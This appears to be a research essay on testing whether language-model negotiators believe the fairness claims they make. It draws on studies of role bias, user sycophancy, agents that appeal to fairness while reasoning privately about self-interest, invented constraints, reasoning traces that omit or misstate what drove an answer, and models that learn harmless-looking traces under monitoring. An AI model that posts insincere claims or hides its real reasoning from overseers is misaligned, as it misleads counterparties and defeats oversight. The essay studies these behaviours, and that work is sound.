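The neutral-judge test is worth running only if having a side changes what models call fair. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested this with four models from 2024. The models had to find the fairest way to divide a few goods among three people who valued them differently, in some versions as a bystander and in others as one of the three. Each model answered each version 100 times. The table shows, for one problem with four goods, what a person received in the model's most common answer when the model was a bystander and when it was that person.

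| Model | Second person's payoff: bystander → in role | Third person's payoff: bystander → in role |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 → 40 | 52 → 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 20 → 20 | 97 → 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 → 40 | 52 → 54 |
| GPT-4o | 60 → 20 | 52 → 54 |

Only Gemini did substantially better for itself, and only in one role. Claude and GPT-4o did worse for themselves as the second person. Claude left out a good that was worth 20 to itself and no more than 4 to anyone else. The rise from 52 to 54 reflects a slightly different value for the same good. In a second problem, GPT-4o raised its payoff from 43 to 52 as the third person, while Gemini cut its own from 93 to 48 as the second. In an earlier study, people who answered the same problems showed no significant change when they had a stake.

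These results don't support a general self-serving bias in the four models, and the role may not have caused every change. In the problem shown in the table, the versions with a role also listed the goods and people in a different order, and order alone can change the answers a great deal. When Hosseini and Khanna shuffled the goods in the second problem without giving the model any role, the share of Llama's most common answer fell by 51 percentage points and a different answer became the most common.

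Christian and Mazor found a much more consistent effect when the interested party was the model's user. They wrote 60 disputes, over matters such as kitchen cleaning and inheritance, with a full account from each party. Versions of a dispute differed only in the order of the accounts and in which one the user labelled "my side". Labelling a party's account this way raised GPT-4.1's support for that party by 9.34 logits on average, enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against the party into odds of more than 100 to 1 in its favour. The shift was 16.10 logits for the small model Qwen2.5-7B and favoured the user in all 60 disputes, whereas GPT-4.1 shifted against the user in a minority of them. An agent bargaining for an owner is in much the same position, because it receives the owner's case as the one it is there to help.

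Each model also received a verdict attributed to a copy of itself that did not know which party was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. They may be right, but the result also fits sincere conviction, since a plaintiff who sincerely believes in their case will also reject a ruling more often when it goes against them.

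More recent models demand a good share when it is their own. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four pirates dividing ten items, described the items they would receive and asked whether their share was acceptable. They compared the answers with those of 150 people given the same scenarios. When everyone's items were visible and the division met one of three common standards for a reasonable share, people accepted their share 86% of the time, DeepSeek-70B 73% and GPT-5.6 Terra 19%.

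In another version, the pirates could swap bundles. All the models made more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people made fewer than half. Most models never swapped for a worse bundle to help another pirate, though a substantial fraction of people did. Judging by their written reasoning, three models considered only their own payoff in 30.9% of responses. Many of these responses were about whether to swap, a question that invites that kind of thinking.

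A model may accept few shares because it applies a strict rule to everyone, not because it favors itself. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, may apply the rule that nobody should prefer another person's bundle to their own. If it would also call the same share unacceptable for a stranger, it has no self-serving bias. Han and colleagues did not ask the models to judge as impartial observers, so their results can't show how much of the strictness comes from having a stake. They also found that replacing "acceptable" with "fair" lowered approval in every model. An experimenter who asks the negotiator what is acceptable and the neutral judge what is fair would therefore mistake the effect of the wording for bias.

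### How many answers the test needs

Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the experimenter needs enough answers to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the answers in each condition have a standard deviation of 10 and the experimenter collects 50 per condition. The standard error of each average is 10/√50, or about 1.41. The standard error of the difference between two averages is

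√(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2.

An overstatement of 8 is then four standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 12. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would detect an overstatement of 8 about 98% of the time, but one of 4 only about half the time. Halving the standard error to 1 would take 200 answers per condition.

Overstatement and bias are both calculated from the believed share, *f*, so an error in *f* affects both. If the sample puts *f* at 64 when it is really 62, the overstatement comes out as 6 instead of 8 and the bias as 14 instead of 12, and some posturing would look like conviction. It may therefore be worth collecting extra answers to the question that estimates *f*.

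Averages can also hide what the model is doing. A model that always answers close to 60 can have the same average as one that answers 50 half the time and 70 the other half. The second model is switching between an equal split and a split by contribution, and it never gives 60 as the fair number. Its standard deviation is exactly 10, so the calculation above would show no sign of the problem. The experimenter should look at the individual answers before subtracting anything.

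Fifty answers about one dispute also measure the overstatement only in that dispute. If the true overstatement varies between disputes with a standard deviation of 6, an experiment with 30 disputes would estimate the average with a standard error of √((6² + 2²)/30), or about 1.2. Repeating the question adds no information if the experimenter has set the model to always choose the most likely next word. Han and colleagues used that setting where they could, so they measured uncertainty across scenarios and participants.

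### Is any prompt neutral?

Collecting more answers reduces random noise but doesn't correct for a slanted question. Even in a fresh context, a model may infer a good deal from the question. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, held 12,000 conversations with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Over four messages, the user came across as someone from one of 20 professions, from judge to payday lender, without expressing a moral opinion. The model then rated how wrong an act was on a scale from 0 to 100.

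GPT-4.1 mini's average ratings differed between the most lenient and the harshest profession by 36.2 points for breaking the law and 36.8 points for depriving someone of pleasure. Gemini's widest range was 21.7 points, again for breaking the law, while its ratings for killing hardly varied. Comparing the extremes of 20 groups exaggerates the typical effect, and both models are small and answered without reasoning first. But the researchers couldn't create the condition with no role that they had wanted, because in pilot runs the models attributed a profession to the user even after a generic introduction. A question about the joint sale that sounds like it comes from a procurement manager may therefore get a different answer from one that sounds like it comes from an arbitrator.

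A prompt that assigns no role can also produce a summary that favours one side. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions as a judge, as a lawyer for one of the parties or with no role. They then compared the share of facts favourable to a party that each summary included with the share of unfavourable ones. In criminal cases, summaries written with no role included facts favourable to the defence at a rate 4.7 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, compared with a gap of 1.2 points for summaries written as a defence lawyer. When a second model evaluated the summaries, the gaps were 4.8 and 4.1 points, and the figures varied so much that it is uncertain which gap is larger. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that leaving out the role produces a balanced summary.

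The pronouns in a prompt may also affect the model's fairness judgments. According to *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026), several families of models were less likely to classify a sentence as fair if it used "you". A negotiator's prompt will probably contain "you supplied 70% of the parts", while a neutral judge's will contain "firm A supplied 70% of the parts". Using the firms' names in both would remove that difference.

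The experimenter can cancel some of the remaining slant by asking every question twice, with the firms' order reversed the second time, and by labelling the firms with random letters, as Christian and Mazor did. Any slant left after that may be a real preference for one fairness rule, which is part of what the neutral share is meant to capture.

Part of the bias can also be measured without a neutral question. Suppose the model represents firm A in one negotiation and firm B in another with the same facts, and believes *a* is fair for firm A and *b* for firm B. The two biases add up to

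(*a* − *n*) + (*b* − (100 − *n*)) = *a* + *b* − 100.

The neutral share does not affect the sum of the two biases. If the model believes 62 is fair for whichever firm it represents, the biases total 24 even if the neutral prompt is badly slanted. The neutral answer only determines how the 24 is divided between the two roles.

Varying the wording is the main way to protect the estimate of overstatement. Suppose rewording a question typically moves the average answer by 5. With only one wording for the public claim and one for the private question, the standard error of the overstatement rises from 2 to about 7.3, and an overstatement of 8 is weak evidence. Using ten wordings of each, with five answers per wording, keeps the total at 50 answers per condition but lowers the standard error to 3, so an overstatement of 8 is detectable again.

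### Following instructions without believing them

A model may give a one-sided answer because its instructions call for one. Cho and colleagues told the model that it was a lawyer representing a client, and asked it to present the supporting arguments and rebut the likely counterarguments. A model that complied would write a slanted summary whatever it thought of the case. Legally trained readers judged all the defence summaries by OpenAI's o1 favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries, though they reviewed only five criminal cases. This is evidence that models can advocate when instructed to. In the joint sale example, it bears on the claimed share but doesn't settle the believed share.

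When an experimenter asks a negotiating agent for its private view, the agent's instructions are still in the context, so if it answers 70, it may believe 70 or may still be arguing for its client. The question about strangers helps because an instruction to get the best price for firm A doesn't cover two other companies. If the agent says 70 for its own side in private but awards the matching stranger 50, its private answer was probably advocacy, or a belief it held only while its client stood to gain. If it awards the stranger 70 as well, conviction is more likely, but the model may have noticed the resemblance between the cases and repeated its answer. Changing the product, the currency and the size of the sale would make the resemblance harder to notice, and so would placing the question among several unrelated disputes.

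A role may also change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini held to this so firmly under questioning that they describe it as a change of belief. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. By contrast, a message telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always brought it out of the characters in MASK's scenarios. In one scenario, Gemini played a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach, and it added stage directions about his posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model writing such fiction intends to deceive anyone.

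This objection is weaker for agents in real markets, where a model that haggles over an employee's folding bike actually represents that employee and the other side reads its messages. The objection is stronger in laboratory tests with invented firms, because the model may treat the whole negotiation as a story. Its claim of 70 would then be a character's line, and a private answer of 50 would show only that the model had stopped playing the character.

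### When the model suspects a test

Models may notice that they are in an experiment. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK and asked whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models found most of them implausible, and much less believable than real customers' prompts. When asked to guess the job of a MASK prompt's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. The question about realism may itself have made the models suspicious, and Smith and colleagues can't say whether the models would have doubted the prompts without being asked.

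If a model suspected it was being tested, the effect on the neutral-judge test would depend on when it became suspicious. A model that was suspicious from the start might make a modest claim, which would hide its usual posturing. One that became suspicious only at the private question might give an even split because that looks safest. An agent that sincerely believed 62 was fair would then report 50, and the experimenter would record a bias of zero and an overstatement of 20.

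A question that belongs in the negotiation is less likely to make the agent suspicious. For example, the firm's owner might ask the agent whether an offer is fair before approving it. The experimenter could add that question to a copy of a real negotiation without inventing a scenario. But the agent would then be answering the person whose side it is on, and in Christian and Mazor's disputes the words "my side" were enough to change the verdict.

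## Private reasoning compared with public statements

Asking a negotiating agent what it thinks is fair can make it suspicious or prompt it to argue further for its client. An experimenter can instead read the agent's reasoning trace. If the agent that publicly claimed 70 had just written in its trace that 50 would be fair, the trace would show the share it believed was fair.

### Who can read the trace

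A reasoning trace is hidden only from certain readers. The other agent in the joint sale can't see it, but the model's developer usually can. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested only open models because the public can't access the traces of closed ones.

A posturer has to hide its lower figure from the counterpart, since a fairness claim can win better terms only if the counterpart at least partly believes it. It has no such reason to hide the figure from the developer. But a developer who reads reasoning traces can also penalise their content, and the model may then learn to write acceptable traces. Hao and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained this way misbehaved while writing harmless-looking traces. An agent trained this way might have learned to write that 70 is fair because similar traces went unpunished.

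### Fairness appeals in supply negotiations

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares private reasoning with public messages in 2,160 negotiations, each between two copies of the same model. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen). A seller whose product cost $30 a unit to make bargained with a buyer who would resell it at $60. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and earned nothing if they failed. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40.

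With low demand, the best order is 40 units, which cost $1,200 to make. The buyer can expect $2,160.63 in revenue from the order, allowing for unsold units. That leaves about $961 to divide after production costs, and an even split would mean a price of about $42 a unit. The agents' instructions told each agent to maximise its own payoff and did not mention fairness.

On every turn, an agent wrote a public message and a private note of its reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, which comes from none of the three companies, compared the two for mismatches. In 56.5% of 13,023 turns, it found that the agent appealed to fairness in public while its private reasoning was purely self-interested. It also found that agents understated how profitable the terms were for them in 14.1% of turns, claimed constraints that did not exist in 9.4%, and called an offer final while planning to continue in 0.7%.

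The rate of fairness mismatches depended on the company and the role:

| Models | Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Google | 63.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen | 59.4% | 50.8% |

These rates are averages over negotiations, whereas the 56.5% counts every turn equally and so gives more weight to long negotiations. The differences between buyers and sellers at Google and Qwen are too large to attribute to chance, but they run in opposite directions, so neither role seems to produce more mismatches in general.

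Liang and Xu also repeated the negotiations with numerical offers only. Agreements fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the agents captured 92.8% of the possible gains instead of 95.4%. The buyers' average share of the gains hardly moved, from 53.5% to 54.8%, but some models changed a good deal:

| Model | Buyer's share with messages | Buyer's share with numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% |
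| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% |

The other five models showed no detectable change. GPT-4o-mini's large shift is hard to interpret because more than a third of the agreements it reached with messages lost money for one side.

So for some models, talking affected the terms each side got. Removing the messages also removed explanations and hints about demand, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of appeals to fairness. Talking also didn't consistently favour the side with the higher mismatch rate. OpenAI's buyers and sellers had equal rates, yet talking favoured the sellers in two of its three models. Google's sellers had a higher rate than its buyers, yet talking favoured the buyers in two of its three models. If mismatched fairness appeals won better terms, one would expect the side that made more of them to gain.

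### What a mismatch is evidence of

Haiku was checking for self-interest, so the 56.5% is not a rate of posturing, which requires an agent to disbelieve its own fairness claim. A negotiator can think only about profit and still believe its claim. For example, an agent that is convinced 70 is fair may use its private note to work out whether the other side will pay 70.

Liang and Xu gave the sellers a payoff goal and told them that the private field was for their "true strategic thinking" and that the buyer would not see it. An agent that follows these instructions is likely to write self-interested notes about payoffs there, whatever it thinks is fair.

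Mismatches can be common even when the notes and messages are unrelated. For example, if 70% of messages appeal to fairness and 80% of notes are purely self-interested, unrelated notes and messages would mismatch in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of turns. Ruling this out requires knowing how often the notes were purely self-interested when the message did *not* mention fairness. If they were self-interested just as often in those turns, the mismatches would be little evidence about the fairness appeals.

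The differences between companies have the same problem. A model can have a low rate because it seldom appeals to fairness in public or because it often considers fairness in private. In separate negotiations between different companies' strongest models, Liang and Xu noticed that GPT-5.2 tended to reason about fair splits, while Gemini-3-Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the gains for itself in its first offers. OpenAI's lower rate may therefore reflect what its models wrote in their notes more than what they told the other side.

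The required format put the public message before the private note. A language model writes its text in order, so the note cannot have produced the message it accompanies, and it is closer to an explanation given afterwards than to a reasoning trace. Seven of the nine models can also reason before they write either one, and the note is separate from that reasoning.

Nobody checked Haiku's labels against human judgments, and Liang and Xu describe them as exploratory. Yao and colleagues told their classifier to ignore phrases like "sounds fair" unless they supported a particular plan. If Haiku counted such customary phrases as appeals to fairness, many of the mismatches involve no real claim about what either side deserves.

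An agent's private and public text can differ in tone even when its position is the same. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) compares the private notes and public messages of bargaining agents that also stated a numerical bid in each. The attitudes matched in only 44.5% of turns. In some of the others, an agent privately dismissed the other side's position but publicly pressed its own. Yet the private and public bids were often identical. Some agents did soften their demands in public. When an agent privately dismissed the other side's position but publicly acknowledged it, its public bid was lower than its private one 39.5% of the time. A fairness experiment needs to record both the share the agent calls fair in its message and the share it calls fair in its reasoning.

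Private notes are still useful for telling errors from lies. One of Liang and Xu's buyers offered $2,400 for 40 units and wrote privately that this left it a small profit. With low demand, it could expect to lose $239. If the buyer had told the seller that it would make a small profit, the claim would have been false, but the note suggests the buyer would have believed it.

### Affirmed, denied or left open

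A better classification would sort traces by whether the agent affirms, denies or doesn't mention the fairness claim itself. Here are three invented traces, each written just before the agent in the joint sale tells the other side that 70 is only fair.

| Invented trace | Label | Believed share |
|---|---|---|
| "We supplied 70% of the parts, and the firm that puts in more should get more out. We're owed 70." | Affirms | 70 |
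| "Neither firm could have made this sale alone, so 50 each would be fair. But they may go higher if I say that 70 is fair." | Denies | 50 |
| "Our target is 65. Open at 70, expect a counteroffer around 55, and mention fairness to keep things friendly." | Silent | Unknown |

If the traces are accurate, the overstatement is 0 in the first case and 20 in the second. In the third it is unknown, and recording it as zero would be a mistake. The agent in that case plans to use the word "fair" for its effect, but it may also think that 70 is fair. A classifier that detects self-interested reasoning would probably label the second and third traces the same way, although only the second contains evidence that the agent disbelieves its own claim.

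*Trilemma* (2026) describes a labelling procedure that would suit this scheme. In its experiments, agents argued for a task on a client's behalf while keeping the client's real reason confidential. One language model labelled the agents' visible behaviour without seeing their reasoning. If it found a false claim or misdirection, another check searched the reasoning written before the message for evidence that the agent knew the claim was false or that the stated reason was not the real one. Planning what to say, believing the claim or being confused did not count.

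The first judge can't see the reasoning, so a cynical trace can't affect how it reads an innocent message. Under the timing rule, Liang and Xu's notes wouldn't count as evidence about the messages they accompany, though a note from an earlier round still could.

It also helps to check the claim and the stated reason separately. Suppose the agent tells the other firm that 70 is fair because it supplied 70% of the parts. In its trace, the agent reasons that 70 is fair because it found the customer, but that the parts are easier to prove. The agent's overstatement is zero because it considers 70 fair in both places, but it has misled the other firm about why it wants 70.

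Some traces will be harder to label. "Contribution would give us 70, though an even split is probably fairer" should count as a denial, because the agent calls a lower share fairer. "70 is about the most I could call fair" should count as an affirmation. A person could check these cases if the classifier were asked to quote the sentence behind each label.

Traces that contain nothing about the fairness claim may be the most common kind, and they limit what an experimenter can conclude. Suppose that out of 100 fairness claims, the traces support 10, contradict 5 and contain nothing about the other 85. The share of posturing could then be anywhere from 5%, if only the contradicted claims count, to 90%, if the 85 count too. Depending on which figure a report used, the agents would look almost entirely honest or almost entirely dishonest.

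### Does the trace show what drove the claim?

These labels are informative only if the trace is related to the message. To test this, Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of the 50 questions, the models almost always included one particular item, such as Einstein. The researchers inserted an instruction into the trace to leave that item out, and the model continued writing as if it had written the instruction itself.

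The contents of a reasoning trace can clearly change a model's answer. Some of the inserted reasons were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. Without an insertion, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. With an extreme reason, DeepSeek-R1 included it 26.4% of the time and the two Qwen models about 8%. With a plausible reason, the rates were 43.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 7.1% for Qwen3-235B and 13.9% for Qwen3-8B.

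Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the item. Another language model judged whether each reply presented the inserted reason as the replying model's own.

| Model | Admitted an extreme reason | Admitted a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models often gave other explanations, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. The true rates of admission may be somewhat higher, because the judge applied a strict standard. The researchers also asked 30,000 follow-up questions, which implies that they questioned models that had kept the item on the list and had nothing to admit. If all of DeepSeek-R1's admissions of a plausible reason came from cases where it had dropped the item, its admission rate in those cases would be about 63%. The same correction barely changes the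 results for extreme reasons.

In one example, Hao and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's system prompt to tell it to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list of important presidents. The model's reasoning trace mentioned the instruction and the need to obey it. When the user asked about Lincoln, the model replied that the list favoured presidents who had reshaped the nation's borders or its government. A negotiator whose system prompt told it to get 70 could invoke the principle of contribution in the same way, and its trace might reveal the instruction. This is a reason to check fairness claims by reading the trace rather than relying on asking the agent afterwards.

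These experiments don't show how often a model leaves an influence out of its trace, because the researchers put the influence there themselves. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied such omissions in three small open models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers. The hint could be an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag in the question's formatting. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they called its reasoning motivated.

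The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it runs. For the expert and formatting hints, they left out traces that mentioned the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would switch, with average scores between 65% and 82%. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random unmotivated one, so guessing would score 50%.

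After the model had finished reasoning, the task was to distinguish models that had followed the hint from models that would have given the same answer anyway. Probes did this better than GPT-5-nano, which read the whole trace, though their advantage was smaller for Llama than for the other two models. GPT-5-nano is small, and a stronger model might do better. Even so, the traces evidently lacked information that was present inside the models.

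In one example, a probe could identify the hinted answer from Qwen-3-8B's internal activity with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace. Accuracy dropped to around chance (25%) in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even when the trace never mentions it.

Mirtaheri and Belkin define motivated reasoning broadly. A model that follows an expert's opinion without mentioning it may still be reasoning sensibly, because the opinion is evidence. Representing firm A in a negotiation, however, is no evidence that firm A deserves more. The models switched answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, where they could calculate the solution. A role might strongly affect fairness judgments for a similar reason, but Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test this.

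An experimenter could adapt the method by treating the agent's role as the hint and comparing its answer in that role with the answer it gives as a neutral judge. But the resulting probe would detect the role's influence, which affects both posturing and sincerely biased agents. Probes trained to detect lies may not separate the two either. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset built for that purpose, but it labels only statements the model believes to be false and ignores deceptive intent and misleading truths.

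### Sincere rationalisation

A trace can omit the real influence on a claim without containing anything the agent believes is false. Suppose that representing the larger supplier inclines an agent towards claiming 70% of the payment. In its trace, the agent starts from the principle that payment should follow contribution, notes that its firm supplied 70% of the parts and concludes that 70% is fair. Each step is defensible, but the trace omits the fact that the agent would have started from a different principle if it had represented the other firm.

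A language model generates each new word based on the text so far, so once its reasoning trace contains a principle, the rest tends to build on it. The inserted sentences in Hao and colleagues' experiments had this kind of effect. A convenient principle that the model writes for itself could have the same effect, much as people who have to argue a side can come to believe in it.

Such a trace affirms the claim, so the agent is sincere by the provisional definition. But its stated reasons poorly explain why it chose 70 rather than the figure it would have given as a neutral judge.

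Switching an agent's role can expose rationalisation. Suppose an agent argues for division by contribution and calls 70 fair when it represents the larger supplier, but argues for an even split and calls 50 fair when it represents the smaller one. If it affirms each claim in its reasoning trace, its role probably determined the principle, but neither trace contains evidence of posturing. If it concludes in its trace as the smaller supplier that division by contribution would be the fair rule, its claim to 50 is posturing.

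An experimenter could also insert a sentence into the agent's reasoning trace to test whether its private judgment affects its public claim. One copy of the negotiation would get "An even split would be fair here", and another would get a sentence of similar length about delivery dates. The sentence about fairness should contain no instruction. Hao and colleagues' insertions told the models what to leave out, so the models may have been obeying them.

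If the agent claims 70 after the sentence about delivery but 50 after the one about fairness, its public claim depends on the fairness judgment in its trace. If it claims 70 both times, the rest of the trace can show whether it believes the claim. An agent that goes on to write "but they supplied far less, so 70 is right" has rejected the inserted judgment and still affirms its claim. One that writes "but 70 would be better for us" has accepted that an even split is fair and is making a claim it doesn't believe.

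## Whether a language-model negotiator can be sincere

So far, an agent has counted as sincere if it says what it believes. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of this idea in 1969, and Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, calls it the orthodox one. Searle held that different kinds of speech express different states of mind, such as a belief for an assertion and an intention for a promise. A speaker is sincere if they are in the state of mind their words express. Unnsteinsson (2023), in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, finds a near-consensus among philosophers that nobody can sincerely assert what they don't believe.

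The agent in the joint sale would meet Searle's condition if it believed that 70 was fair. But the condition gives doubtful results for people who are wrong about their own minds, and a speaker with no beliefs can't meet it.

### Speakers who misjudge their own minds

Eriksson imagines a man, Michael, who thinks he likes cherries but actually doesn't. When someone asks about his tastes, he says "Cherries, yummy". Michael lacks the attitude he expresses, so he fails Searle's condition, although he is describing himself as accurately as he can. Sara thinks she dislikes vanilla ice cream but actually likes it. She wants to sabotage an ice-cream factory whose guards admit only people who love vanilla ice cream, so she tells them that she does. She meets Searle's condition even though she is trying to deceive the guards.

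A negotiating agent could resemble either Sara or Michael. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning trace that 50 is fair and that it will claim 70 for leverage, but then awards 70 to a stranger in its own position and refuses offers that only someone who thought 70 was fair would refuse. Like Sara, it may hold the view it thinks it is faking. Another agent, like Michael, might affirm 70 in its trace but treat 50 as the fair share in everything else it does.

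One way to repair the condition, which Eriksson takes from Ridge, is to count speakers as sincere if they believe they are in the state of mind that they believe their words express. Michael is then sincere and Sara is insincere. But this requires more of a language model than Searle's condition did, because the model must have beliefs about its own beliefs. The closest evidence of such beliefs is what the model writes about itself in a trace or a private answer, but Hao and colleagues found that models often misdescribe why they gave an answer.

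Unnsteinsson argues that unconscious states can determine both what a speaker means and whether they are sincere. In his example, a speaker is convinced that a friend should have a golden bathtub but is too ashamed to admit it, even privately. The speaker says that one "would be nice" and thinks of this as a mere suggestion. If Unnsteinsson is right, an experimenter should sometimes give more weight to the offers an agent refuses than to the view it describes in private.

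There are persuasive counterexamples to the simple rule that speakers are insincere when they don't believe what they assert. In *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, Chan and Kahane (2011) argue that the usual repairs also fail. They give counterexamples to four replacement rules, under which a speaker is insincere if they don't express a belief they hold, don't believe that they hold it, don't assent to it, or don't express any of these states.

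Eriksson concludes that "sincere" has several senses suited to different purposes. Searle's sense is useful for a theory of what speech expresses. Eriksson proposes a more demanding sense for praising or blaming speakers. The speaker must think they have the state of mind they express and must want the listener to learn of it. They must not want the listener to infer some other state that they think they lack, and they must be justified in saying what they say.

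The rule about inference applies to St Athanasius, whose persecutors rowed past him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied. He believed what he said but meant to mislead them. An agent that privately thinks 50 is fair could mislead in the same way by writing "plenty of firms would call 70 fair". The rule about justification applies to a man who has repeatedly broken a promise to be faithful and makes it again, fully intending to keep it. A negotiator that has considered only its own side's arguments breaks this rule in a similar way, even if it believes them.

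Motives can also make a speaker insincere. *Moral licensing, instrumental apology and insincerity aversion* defines sincerity as a match between someone's stated or implied intentions and their true ones. A donor who gives partly for reputation is insincere if they claim to be purely altruistic. By this standard, an agent that believes 70 is fair but mentions fairness only to raise the price is sincere about the share but may be insincere about its motive.

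### If "fair" expresses an attitude

Searle's condition needs a different reading if "70 is fair" doesn't state a belief. Expressivists hold that moral language mainly expresses attitudes such as approval. On this view, calling a split fair is more like saying "Hurrah" than saying "It is raining". Eriksson points out that a "Hurrah" can be sincere or insincere even though it can't be true or false. A sincere fairness claim would then require the attitude it expresses, and nobody would need to establish what share was really fair to judge its sincerity.

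Approving of a split as *fair* presumably means approving of it for anyone in the same position, even when it leaves one's own side with less. Merely liking the money isn't enough, or every greedy claim would be sincere. An agent that sincerely approves of division by contribution should still endorse that rule when it represents the smaller supplier. This standard is stricter than requiring the agent to believe its claims, because a self-serving negotiator may believe each claim when it makes it, yet show no lasting approval of any rule.

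### The sceptical argument

Whichever state sincerity requires, a language model may not have it. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A fairness claim is sincere only if the speaker believes it.
2. A belief has to be fairly stable across contexts and has to guide what its holder does.
3. A language model's answers about what is fair change with the role it has been given.
4. So the model has no belief about what is fair, and there is nothing for its claims to be sincere about.

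If the sceptic is right, the agent has no believed share and its overstatement is undefined.

The sceptic's argument changes little if, like an expressivist, we reject the requirement of belief. An attitude of approval also has to last for some time and affect behaviour, so the sceptic can make the same argument about attitudes.

The requirement of stability is easier to challenge, because people's views of fairness also change with their roles. Thompson and Loewenstein's students named different fair wages depending on which side they were assigned, and nobody concludes that they had no beliefs. The sceptic can reply that a person's biased belief at least outlasts the occasion. Schwardmann and colleagues found that most of the shift in debaters' factual beliefs remained the next day, whereas an agent's view disappears when its conversation ends. This gives the other party a reason not to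 rely on the agent's conviction in a later deal, but the agent may still have a view during this one.

Evidence that a model's answer changes with its role isn't enough to show insincerity, since a sincerely biased agent would show the same effect. It also matters how much the answer changes with the wording of the question. If the model says that 62 is fair for whichever firm it represents, and stays within a few points of 62 when the experimenter rewords the question, it has a steady but biased view in each role. If its answers ranged from 45 to 80 depending on the wording, the sceptic would have a much better case. Yamin and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities were an imperfect but useful guide to their medical decisions. There is no comparable result on whether models' fairness claims guide their actions.

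A more sweeping objection is that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track what is true because doing so helps it predict the next word.

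In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider it plausible that models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual measurements may be wrong even if the beliefs exist. In one such method, researchers ask a model the same question many times and treat the share of matching answers as its confidence. If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, the researchers infer that it is about 95% confident.

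This method is especially risky for fairness claims. A model that answers 70 in 60 trials and 50 in the other 40 might be 60% confident that 70 is fair, or it might be switching between two fairness rules.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for a model's beliefs in the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. They set out four criteria for calling a pattern in these numbers a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

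- **Accuracy:** the pattern should usually mark true statements as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise, belief would not help explain why the model performs well.
- **Coherence:** the pattern should respect logic and survive rewording. A model that believes "Paris is in France" should disbelieve "Paris is not in France".
- **Uniformity:** the same pattern should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
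- **Use:** the model should rely on the pattern when it decides what to write.

No single criterion is enough. In 2023, researchers trained probes to recognise true statements from a model's internal activity, and the probes were highly accurate on the original data. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had probably learned something other than truth.

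Accuracy is hard to test for fairness claims because there is no agreed set of correct answers. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims, such as "humans have free will", from the test for the same reason. An experimenter could use claims that almost everyone accepts, such as that it is unfair to pay one of two identical workers half as much as the other. But a probe trained on such claims might detect what most people say about fairness instead of what the model believes. In a negotiation, it might also detect what the agent's client would like to be fair.

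Uniformity could help with this problem. If a probe trained on settled facts also worked on many other subjects, an experimenter could try it on "70 is fair for firm A". This would be reasonable only if the model handled fairness the same way it handles facts. There is already weak evidence against full uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which the internal direction that marked truth differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

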